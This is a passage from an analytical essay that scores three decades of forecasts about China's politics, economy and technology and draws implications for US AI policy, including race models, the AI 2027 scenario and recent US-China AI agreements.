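The study had no question about whether the Communist Party would stay in power. It also has serious weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. The groups were small, and people spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. The researchers deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

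### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

In 2011, the US intelligence community's research agency began the forecasting tournament that showed the value of precise percentages. Five teams competed on more than 200 questions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The method was 60% more accurate than the simple average of untrained people working alone, and 40% more accurate than the other teams.

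Better statistical methods for combining forecasts contributed the largest gain, about 35%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets contributed about 10% each. Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. They were mostly generalists. They did as well the following year, although some psychologists had expected them to do worse once they were no longer lucky.

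Some of the questions were about China's quarterly growth and the risk of clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. But Tetlock and his co-authors report accuracy for all the questions together, so their figures don't show how well anyone forecast China.

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have since explained that the evidence is narrower than this suggests. When the column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions in the main comparison had closed.

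That comparison covered forecasts from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. A statistical combination of forecasts from all the project's survey participants, both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities.

No data exist on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and the superforecasters did not have their own prediction market until the following year. The result therefore reflects the methods as much as the people. It also doesn't test area expertise, because an analyst who knows East Asia may have been betting on the oil price. It does show that outsiders whose forecasts are combined well can beat a market of professionals with access to classified information, at least over a few months.

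### Experts and superforecasters on AI

A newer test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, is more directly relevant to technology. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They made their last updates on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

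By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. The average of their forecasts would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

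On AI, however, the experts did better, although both groups expected too little progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average over four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, these probabilities have squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The two groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually arrived. In the 2023 forecasts of Chinese AI, the specialists were the ones who expected too little progress.

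Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, which was also hard to beat in Tetlock's first study. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which suit such rules. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

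### Models of political instability

Statistical models of political upheaval bear more directly on whether the Party will last. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. Its members included Goldstone, who had predicted in 1995 that China would face a terminal crisis.

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues identified 141 episodes of instability worldwide from 1955 to 2003, including civil wars, genocides, the collapse of democracies or of central government, and radical revolutions. An episode began in 1.9% of the roughly 7,500 country-years in their data.

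For 117 of the episodes they had reliable data from two years earlier. They compared each of these countries with three others, chosen at random from the same region and year, that had stayed stable. Within each group of four, the model estimates the chance that country *i* is the one heading for trouble as

P(*i*) = e^(β·x_i) / Σ e^(β·x_j)

Here x_i lists country *i*'s characteristics, β gives the weight of each, and the sum runs over all four countries. The model uses only four characteristics: the type of regime, the infant mortality rate, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It classified more than 80% of the cases correctly.

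That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because instability is rare. Suppose the model correctly flags 80% of the countries heading for instability and wrongly flags 20% of the stable ones. Among 1,000 country-years, 19 would precede instability, and the model would flag about 15 of them along with 196 stable ones. A flagged country would therefore have about a 7% chance of instability (15 in 211), which is several times the average risk, but most warnings would still be false.

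Regime type was the model's strongest predictor of instability. Full democracies and full autocracies were the most stable, and partial democracies divided by factions were the least. China counts as a full autocracy, which puts it in a low-risk group, though its treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs would raise its score. The model implies that China's risk would rise most if it began to hold real elections in a divided society, which is similar to the lesson the Party's leaders drew from the Soviet collapse.

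Goldstone and his co-authors concluded that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions or demography. This later research gives a reason to doubt his 1995 forecast for China, which relied heavily on demography.

The model also does not test the liberalization forecasts, because it leaves out peaceful transitions to democracy. If China had become a democracy without large-scale violence in 2015, the year Rowen predicted, the researchers would not have counted the change as instability.

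*V-Forecast*, a model from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has a similar limitation. It uses more than 400 variables to estimate the risk that each of 169 countries will become less democratic within two years. V-Dem already puts China in its lowest category, closed autocracy, so China cannot drop to a lower one. The model can help forecast democratic decline in India or Hungary, but not the end of Party rule in China.

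Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, built two much smaller models from the Task Force's data to forecast instability one and two years ahead. They wanted users to see the reason for every prediction. Seeing the reason makes it easier for a country expert to object that, for example, a variable means something different in China.

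Slides from Parus Analytics describe superforecasters as about as accurate as the Task Force's models, which score about 80%. The comparison is rough. The 80% is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a country that became unstable than to one that didn't, so a coin toss would score 50%. The superforecasters answered different questions over shorter periods.

### Yan Xuetong's 82.3%

Jia (2026) reports in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* that Yan reviewed his own predictions about China and the world up to 2023 and counted 82.3% of them as accurate.

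The figure means little unless we know how hard the questions were. In Tetlock's long-range study, non-specialists gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% for 89% of the border questions, but someone who always answered "no change" would have got 85% right. A forecaster who mostly predicts that existing trends will continue can reach 80% without much insight. A percentage of correct answers also ignores confidence, so a prediction that Yan thought slightly more likely than not counts the same as one he was sure of. And Yan judged the results himself, which matters most when a prediction is vague.

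His new forecasts for 2035 have the same problems. Most of them say that something "may" happen. For example, competition between China and the United States may remain intense with little risk of direct war, Brazil and Russia may side with China, and France and Germany may stay fairly neutral. Few of these forecasts could be scored in a way that both a supporter and a critic would accept. His forecast that India's economy may be larger than Japan's could be, but it is an easy prediction because the two were already about the same size in 2025.

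Yan also discusses whether Donald Trump will leave office on schedule, but his summary doesn't mention who will lead China in 2035. One reader of the translation called this "a big hole" and assumed the reasons were obvious. A scholar in Beijing can't safely publish a forecast of Xi's succession, so even an honest score for Yan's forecasts excludes one of the most important questions about China.

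### From many short forecasts to one long one

Some of these results probably apply to China. In both of the broad tests, extending the current trend was hard to beat, and experts overestimated the chance of change. Forecasts that China would soon democratize or collapse fit that pattern. The evidence from nuclear weapons suggests that specialists are most likely to have an advantage when the outcome depends on a technical process with visible steps. One such forecast about China is US intelligence's 2011 estimate, made just after the first flight, of how many stealth fighters the country would have in 2020.

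These contests also understate what specialists contribute. Gardner and Tetlock estimate that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of a careful reader of *The Economist*. But that reader depends on journalists and scholars who know the country. A contest measures how well people turn available knowledge into probabilities. If nobody studied China, the superforecasters would have much less to work with.

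Forecasters who are accurate over a few months may not be accurate over decades. In the 2022 tournament, the views of the most accurate short-range forecasters about risks by 2100 did not differ systematically from those of less accurate participants. Tetlock and his co-authors project that forecasts of border changes would be no better than chance after about fifty years, while nuclear specialists would still beat chance after a century. Both projections extend curves fitted to only three points in time, so they are little more than guesses.

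China's record is too short to settle who forecasts it best. The nuclear specialists' advantage over non-specialists was about 0.40 standard deviations per question. By a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about (2.8 / 0.40)² ≈ 49 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size. China has had only four full, separate decades since its reforms began in 1978. Researchers could ask many questions about each decade, but the answers would not be independent, because the fall of the Communist Party would change most of them at once.

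Rare events also make forecasters hard to compare. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been, they would have scored worse, with an average score of 0.85 against 0.73. One outcome is not enough to tell whether the specialists judged the risk better or were lucky.

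The Party's survival is just as little help in choosing between two low estimates of its risk.

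## The errors that recur

Forecasts about China have gone wrong in similar ways for thirty years, whether the forecaster knew the country well or reasoned from patterns elsewhere. Some careful forecasts that proved right attracted little notice. In September 1999 the US National Intelligence Council held a seminar on China's next five years. The specialists, including David Shambaugh, thought the regime could handle most of its problems and considered its failure by 2005 possible but "less than likely".

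The table lists that judgement with sixteen other forecasts that events have at least partly tested.

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Method | Error | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstone, 1995 | Terminal crisis | 2010 | Structural model | Too much change | The state would run short of jobs and money |
| Rowen, 1996 | At least Partly Free | 2015 | Structural model | Too much change | Higher income would bring freedom |
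| Intelligence Council seminar, 1999 | Regime failure "less than likely" | 2005 | Area expertise | Right | None |
| Clinton, 2000 | Trade would open politics | None | Structural model | Too much change | The Party would give way |
| Kapp, 2000 | Trade law would not bring multi-party democracy | None | Area expertise | Right so far | None |
| Chang, 2001 | End of Party rule | 2011 | Area expertise | Too much change | The state could not rescue its banks |
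| Gilley, 2004 | Democratic transition | About 2020 | Both | Too much change | Discontent would split the elite |
| Gates, July 2009 | "A handful" of stealth fighters | 2025 | Area expertise | China too weak | Production would stay slow |
| The Economist, 2011 | Largest economy at market rates | 2018 | Structural model | China too strong | Chinese prices and the yuan would rise quickly |
| US intelligence, 2011 | About 50 stealth fighters | 2020 | Area expertise | Right | None |
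| OECD, 2012 | Largest economy at PPP | 2016 | Structural model | About right | None |
| Pettis, 2012 | Growth of 3.5% or less | 2020 | Both | China too weak | Debt would force a sharp slowdown |
| Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan, 2014 | China "can't innovate" | None | Area expertise | China too weak | Party control would stifle invention |
| Lardy, 2014 | Private firms would drive growth | None | Area expertise | Too much change | Private firms would keep getting credit |
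| Pritchett and Summers, 2014 | 5% yearly growth per person | 2023 | Structural model | About right | None |
| Lee, 2018 | Data would give China the lead in AI | None | Area expertise | China too strong | More users would mean better models |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | Language models two or three years behind | 2025 (implied) | Area expertise | China too weak | Dependence would mean a long lag |

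Forecasts based on area expertise were right three times and wrong six times, and those based on structural models were right twice and wrong four times. Forecasts using either method alone were therefore right a third of the time, but a different choice of forecasts would change those rates. The other two misses combined the methods.

The six wrong forecasts about politics or the state's role in the economy all overestimated how much would change. This was partly inevitable, because the Party kept power, so the only wrong forecasts about its survival were those that predicted it would lose power. Forecasts of China's economic size and technology could be too high or too low, and the wrong ones included both.

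### How much comes from selection

Suppose 200 people published forecasts in 2001. Ten predicted that the Party would collapse within a decade, and 190 predicted that it would last. If later writers recall eight of the ten but only five of the 190, then 62% of the remembered forecasts are wrong, compared with 5% of all 200.

The track record probably underrepresents correct and cautious forecasts. American Diplomacy's *Is China Unstable* (1999) correctly predicted that China would stay politically stable in the short term, but few people cite it. Many specialists avoid forecasting altogether. Asia Society's *Asking the Right China Questions* introduces a yearly report on what to watch in China, but says the goal "is not to predict China's future". That is a reasonable choice, but it leaves fewer cautious forecasts to score.

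Some mistakes were common among careful scholars, so selection can't explain every error. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), Nathan wrote that many China specialists and democracy theorists, himself included, had expected the regime to fall after Tiananmen.

A fair sample would start from a list of publications and years chosen before anyone looked at the forecasts. It would include predictions that little would change, which are easy to overlook. Readers could then score the texts as Lehner and colleagues scored documents on Iran and Iraq. A small start could be the *Journal of Democracy*, which Nathan (2009) recalls examined China's democratic prospects in 1998, in 2003 and once more after that. Its 2003 issue carried opposing views, including Gilley's argument in *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003) that the Party's institutions fell far short of what a modernizing country needed.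 But a journal about democracy will attract people who expect democracy, so the sample would still lean toward that prediction.

### Treating the Party as passive

Many forecasters predicted growing pressure on the Party but assumed that its leaders would not respond in new ways. Bad bank debts are the clearest example. Eslake (2020), in *How vulnerable is China*, points out that when state firms owe money to state banks, the debt and the loan are entries on the same owner's balance sheet. The government can write off the loans and put new money into the banks, which is what it did.

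Chang could have checked whether the government had the means to do this. Nicholas Lardy, replying to him in *China and the WTO*, noted that government revenue had risen by 90% between 1997 and 2001. State employment had also fallen by 34 million, almost a third, in four years. Much of the shock Chang expected from WTO entry had therefore already come, and the Party had survived it.

The Party also learned from its close call in 1989. Its main lesson, according to the Taiwanese sociologist Chih-jou Jay Chen in *A Coming Collapse or a Regime Effective in Managing Dissent?*, was to prevent any visible split among its leaders. Forecasters who expected a repeat of 1989 were counting on a split that the leaders were trying hard to prevent.

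Pritchett and Summers don't fit this explanation, because they gave the Party no credit for adapting and their growth forecast was still close. Growth depends on millions of decisions that partly average out, whereas the Party's survival can depend on what a few leaders do in a crisis. Assuming that the Party always adapts is no better than ignoring its ability to adapt, since any outcome short of collapse would then count as proof. Forecasts would be more useful if forecasters named the likely remedy in advance and checked whether the government could afford it.

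### Relying on one comparison

Forecasters who expected democracy compared China with Taiwan and South Korea, and those who expected collapse compared it with the Soviet Union. The historian Arthur Waldron wrote in Commentary's *A Free and Democratic China* that to suppose China could avoid the Soviet Union's fate was "to blind oneself to reality". In all three places the old regime lost power, so a forecast based on any of them assumes that the Chinese Communist Party will too and leaves only the timing open. Few forecasters compared China with Vietnam or Cuba, where communist parties still rule.

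Listing the differences between two countries doesn't help if the forecast stays the same. In *China at the Tipping Point* (2013), Nathan drew on East Germany in 1989 to explain how protest might spread. He noted that China was not a client state, its economy was growing faster than its neighbours', and its police were better at repression. All three differences favoured the Party, but he still thought its resilience was approaching its limits.

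Tom Standage's comparison of Chinese companies with Japanese and South Korean ones worked much better. He used two cases and argued that companies that begin by copying learn to invent, a process that did not require a change of government. The writer in American Diplomacy did well to reject a comparison between 1999 and 1989, which he thought misleading because the 1989 crisis had grown out of broken promises of political reform.

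### Treating a chain of plausible steps as nearly certain

The chapter subtitles in Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China* read like links in a chain: state firms are dying, the banks will fail, and WTO entry will trigger collapse. Written out in full, his argument needs about five things to happen:

1. Imports ruin many state firms.
2. Their unpaid loans sink the banks.
3. The government can't afford a rescue.
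4. Scattered protests join into a national movement.
5. The Party splits or gives way.

Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Although each of Chang's five steps was likely, the conclusion was twice as likely to be false as true. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, Chang would have needed to be about 99% sure of every step (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

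The Party might also have fallen for some other reason. A revolutionary regime's risk of falling is 1.5% a year, or about 14% over ten years. Including that risk brings the total probability to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.14 ≈ 42%. A forecast of 42% would still have been bold in 2001, but its squared error would have been 0.18 instead of 0.90.

This kind of calculation can also mislead, because anyone can make an event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. The steps may also share a cause. For example, a government too poor to save its banks would probably be too poor to buy off protesters. Forecasts with few steps can fail too, as Rowen's did at the step from income to freedom.

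### Wrong dates and moving dates

Some forecasters were right about the direction of change but wrong about its timing or size. Pettis correctly expected China's growth to slow. But very fast growth nearly always slows, and no regime lasts forever, so the date and the numbers provide most of the information in such a forecast.

Forecasters often move a predicted date when it gets close. In 1996 Rowen expected a freer China by 2015, and in 2001 he expected it by 2020. He sounded optimistic when a columnist for Reason (2013) telephoned him two years before his original deadline. Chang moved his date from 2011 to 2012, then wrote in *Thunder in the East* (2016) that the regime "may not survive the decade".

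Changing a date can be the right response to new evidence, as when the consultancy Cebr moved its forecast for China's economy overtaking that of the United States from 2028 to 2045. A forecaster who has missed once should also become less confident. Chang became slightly less confident, since his later "may not survive" is weaker than the "Bet on it" he attached to 2012.

### Following the latest news

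Experts' views on whether the Party will survive have shifted with events. After 1989, Nathan expected the regime to fall, but he called it "increasingly stable" in 2003 and saw it nearing its limits in 2013. Levine (2015), in *Is China Cracking Up*, contrasts Shambaugh's essay on the Party's endgame with his 2008 book on how it had adapted. *The Chinese Political Order* describes another leading specialist who, around 2013, co-wrote an article calling the Party's fall inevitable. These scholars had reasons to change their minds, but they seem to have overcorrected.

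Forecasters in other fields also assume that current trends will continue. Zhang recalls that in 1981, after American inflation had passed 10%, a handbook of forecasting included fourteen major predictions that it would keep rising for at least a decade. Within two years it had fallen to 3.8%.

Recent examples include claims of both China's instability and its success. After Xi purged senior generals, social media accounts reported troops on Beijing's streets and hinted at civil war, according to The American Conservative. The reports were baseless, and no war followed. By October 2026, Novara Media's *How China Defied the End of History* (2026) was presenting China's system as outperforming the West. Francis Fukuyama, who argued in 1989 that liberal democracy had no serious rival left, has also reconsidered. People's Daily Online's *As the world turns east, Francis Fukuyama revises his predictions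 on China* (2026) reports his view that his predictions will have been wrong if China stays on its present course. The Party's newspaper had every reason to publicize this view, and Fukuyama has not concluded that China will stay on that course.

Extending a trend is often a good method, and it beat the experts in Tetlock's first study, but choosing which trend to extend is difficult. In 1990 a forecaster could have extended a year of turmoil or four decades of Party rule, and extending Party rule would have given the more accurate forecast.

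### Hopes and policy needs

Forecasters sometimes predict what they want or what their policy requires. Chih-jou Jay Chen thought that hope had perhaps influenced Chang, "a lover of liberty and justice". Pillsbury (2014), in *Misunderstanding China*, blames Western self-interest. He argues that for six decades Westerners saw China as a check on the Soviet Union or a source of trade and investment, and ignored Chinese statements that contradicted this view.

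Both a hopeful and a gloomy forecast supported the American policy of engagement with China. In public, officials defended the policy by saying that trade would make China freer. In private, they also feared that China might fall apart and become an economic disaster like Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fear of China's Collapse Is Greatly Exaggerated* (March 1999). The first forecast implied that the Party would lose its grip, while the second made its survival seem desirable.

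A forecaster's motives are more useful for deciding which forecasts need a closer check than for judging whether a forecast is wrong. Kapp was lobbying for the trade law and still forecast its limits correctly.

### Did Westerners project their own values onto China?

Ang (2018), in *Summary of the ESID Annual Adrian Leftwich Memorial Lecture*, thinks Western observers wrongly concluded that China had reformed its economy without reforming its politics because they divided countries into democracies and autocracies and so looked for elections. In her view, Deng's bureaucratic reforms brought accountability, competition and some limits on power into one-party rule.

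Projection accounts well for the liberalization forecasts. It may also help explain the forecasts of an innovation ceiling, which rested on the assumption that only a free society could be inventive. But people in China made some of the same forecasts. China's own leaders hoped that WTO membership would push through market reforms, and Chang said that the most dire predictions came from economists inside the country. Projection also can't explain every error on Pillsbury's list. American administrations long believed that China would stay allied with the Soviet Union, an outcome they feared.

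### Incentives

Hoo (2016), in *Bearish Predictions Come Out of Vested Interests*, notes that forecasts of disaster attract attention even when they are wrong, and that some forecasters may profit from falling share prices. He still considers flawed assumptions the more basic problem. Chen thought Chang's book sold well because it specified when and where the collapse would begin. Rowen gave a non-commercial reason for naming a year, writing that it was "useful for stimulating debate".

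Chang thought the incentives favoured caution. "No one, we know, has ever been fired for extrapolating," he wrote in his 2001 reply to critics. He had a point about large organizations, where an analyst who is wrong alone suffers more than one who is wrong with everybody else, but writers of popular books have the opposite incentive.

Neither incentive explains Shambaugh very well. He risked his reputation for caution, and one colleague Levine quotes found his essay "unusually definitive". Waldron, another specialist, called Chang's work "the best book I know about China's future" in the publisher's list of praise.

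### Poor data

Unreliable statistics make some forecasts impossible to score. Moody's, a ratings agency, expected growth of 4% in both 2024 and 2025, according to The Japan Times (2024). That was too low if the official figure of 5% for each year is right, but too high if growth was below 3% in both years, as Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* estimates.

Analysts can work around bad data by using figures that officials have no reason to inflate, as Lardy did in 2002. China's customs service had to hand over the tariffs on any imports it reported, so it was unlikely to exaggerate imports. They had risen by 70% from 1997 to 2001, and tariff cuts could explain no more than a fifth of the increase. Lardy concluded that the economy must have been growing strongly.

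Forecasters can also use doubts about the data to excuse a failed forecast. A writer in Asia Times observed in June 2026 that when events contradict a forecast, a disciplined forecaster questions the model, while others insist that the data must be fake. Poor data explain little about the failed political forecasts, since anyone could see without statistics that the Party was still in power.

### Chance, and Xi's succession

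Some forecasts may have failed because of events nobody could have foreseen, above all the choice of Xi as leader. Joseph Fewsmith, a political scientist at Boston University, and Nathan debated that choice in *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*. By Fewsmith's account, the retired leader Jiang Zemin still had enough influence to stop Hu Jintao's protégé, Li Keqiang, from taking over. Then Bo Xilai, whom the Party had passed over in favour of Xi, apparently plotted with the head of security to reverse the decision. Fewsmith calls this a failed coup. Bo's career ended after a quarrel with his police chief exposed his wife's part in the murder of a British businessman.

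The Atlantic Council finds that freedom in China improved slightly between 2000 and 2009 but has slowly declined since Xi took office. Even the careful specialists at the 1999 seminar did not foresee this reversal. They correctly predicted that the regime would survive, but they expected its politics to keep becoming more regular and predictable.

Chance only partly excuses the failure to foresee Xi, because Fewsmith also gives reasons to expect a leader like him. The Party governs by handing down tasks, and a leader needs loyal subordinates to carry them out, so power tends to concentrate at the top. He argues that what outsiders took for stable rules under Jiang and Hu was partly a balance between weak leaders. Even the retirement rules began in a power struggle, when Jiang lowered the age limit largely to force out a rival.

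Nathan replied that Xi had used the Party's institutions and strengthened some of them. He took the leadership chosen in 2017 as a hint that Xi meant to respect the age rules, under which leaders retire at 68. In October 2022 Xi took a third term at 69. Nathan had made a similar mistake in 2003, when he expected Jiang to give up command of the military along with his other posts, but Jiang kept it. Both times Nathan was right that the Party would remain stable, but he trusted its rules too much.

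## What the record implies for AI strategy

American AI policy depends on what China will do, but the officials who make it rarely state their expectations in a form that anyone could score. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The size of that risk depends on four forecasts about Beijing:

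- whether it is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, or mainly wants to spread existing AI through the economy
- whether it will merge its competing laboratories into one state project
- whether it would make an agreement about AI with Washington, and keep it
- how it would respond if the United States pulled far ahead

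Washington still has to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Reliable answers about Beijing would make all three decisions easier, but Ryan Fedasiuk, who follows the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

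### Arguments from rivalry

Structural arguments are about what any government in Beijing's position would do. In the simplest formal race model, two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers below show one country's gain in each case.

| This country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when being first is worth a lot | 4 | 1 |
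| Race, when being first is worth less | 2 | 1 |

If being first is worth a lot, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore race and gain 1 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had held back. If being first is worth less, each country's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If it puts the chance of that at *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half.

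In the model, a race is certain if the gain Beijing expects from getting there first is set at 4, but avoidable if it is set at 2. That number has to come from outside the model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that being first is worth a great deal. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and would soon lead to systems powerful enough to decide a war. He also predicted an inevitable arms race between the United States and China, according to *How did Leo do*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of his predictions.

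Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) turned similar reasoning into a month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027*, in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. They expect the leading country to gain such a large military advantage that the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". They based the first two years mostly on trends in computing power and test scores, and warned that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

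### Arguments from Chinese evidence

Area-based arguments start from policy documents, budgets, companies and officials. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding considers AI a general-purpose technology like electricity and applies to it his argument that diffusion matters more than invention. He says the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 by adapting machine tools across almost all of its industries, although it did not dominate the new inventions in chemicals and electricity.

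Ding finds China poorly placed to repeat this. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions in their business. A Chinese technology outlet later described an "impassable chasm" between large language models and their use in industry. China also had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States. Most of this evidence dates from before 2024, so it can't show how quickly Chinese companies have adopted AI since then.

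China's strengths and Beijing's goals are separate questions, and Chinese documents support more than one view of the goals. Ding notes that recent speeches by Party leaders stress spreading AI widely, whereas the government's 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI innovation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who traces how Chinese AI rules take shape, and Kyle Chan, who studies industrial policy, also work from official sources like these. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits the view that Beijing wants AI widely used. In it, China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027.

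CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also relies on Chinese sources but points the other way. It describes a project involving Huawei, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a high-tech zone in Wuhan. The project tests another route to AGI, in which AI agents learn by interacting with the natural world, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. It shows that some Chinese institutions want more than wider use of existing models, though a trial in one city is far from a national race.

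### What had happened by December 2026

Both kinds of argument have produced predictions with dates. The structural side had an early success. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 essay that the United States and China would fight over chips. He expected the fight in 2024, and it came in 2022.

| Claim | Source | Due | Result |
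|---|---|---|---|
| US-China fight over chip restrictions | Kokotajlo, 2021 | 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| Chinese language models two or three years behind | Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023 | 2025 (implied) | Wrong |
| Best Chinese company about six months behind | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | About right |
| Beijing starts to nationalize AI research | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 | No public sign |
| China steals a leading American model | *AI 2027* | February 2027 | Open |
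| AGI | Aschenbrenner | 2027 | Open |

The two claims about mid-2026 both come from *AI 2027* but differed greatly in accuracy. In the first half of the scenario, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the General Secretary commits to a national push and China's AI companies begin sharing their methods. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to a group led by DeepCent, and over 80% of new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power plant.

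In November 2026 Gul described the opposite, with dozens of Chinese companies competing as fiercely with one another as with foreigners. Meituan, a food delivery company, had released a strong model in June that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. The merger in the scenario takes about a year, and an early stage could be secret, so the forecast could still come true. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* also doubted it, at one point giving it a 9% chance.

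The scenario was right about a trend and wrong, so far, about one leader's decision. In older forecasts about China too, growth proved easier to predict than politics.

### Would Beijing make an agreement and keep it?

Beijing has been willing to talk. After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels. In September the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree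 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

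The talks went ahead even though Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Some of the reluctance to go further was American. In September Trump did not want new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. But rules usually constrain the leader more, so it is easy for the country that is behind to call for them, and Xi's position doesn't show that he would accept a limit that hurt Chinese companies.

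Beijing's record of keeping promises is mixed even when outsiders can count the results. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports Bessent's view that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but lagging on $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials said its rare-earth deliveries were also short. China met most of its WTO commitments on time, but those came with deadlines spread over years and judges who could rule against it. Outsiders can't see whether a human approved a military strike, so the Shenzhen pledge will be much harder to check than soybean purchases.

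The incident channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary. One forecast that would test the new channel is that at least one government will publicly confirm, by the end of 2027, that it has used the channel for a real incident.

### What would Beijing do about a large American lead?

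In *AI 2027*, the leaders in Beijing respond to falling behind by stealing OpenBrain's best model, and some of them discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, by contrast, starts from Chinese institutions. It imagines how Beijing might react to Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict its release. In one scenario, the government starts testing Chinese models for dangerous hacking skills before it licenses them. In another, it encourages companies to share their strongest models with selected organizations, as Anthropic did, so that those organizations can fix their software. In both, the government acts because the Party worries about security at home, which a model of two rival countries leaves out.

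China's main visible response so far has been to try to depend less on American technology. Chinese commentators agree that more US curbs will push companies toward self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). The Chinese government has an interest in making the curbs look pointless, but Bessent has offered some support for this view from the American side. He said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was trying to build its own chips. He also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a Huawei system that makes up for weaker chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one computer.

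The available evidence is about how Beijing behaves when it is months behind in AI. Nobody has seen how it would behave if an American company built AGI and China had no prospect of matching it soon, and Xi may not have decided how he would respond.

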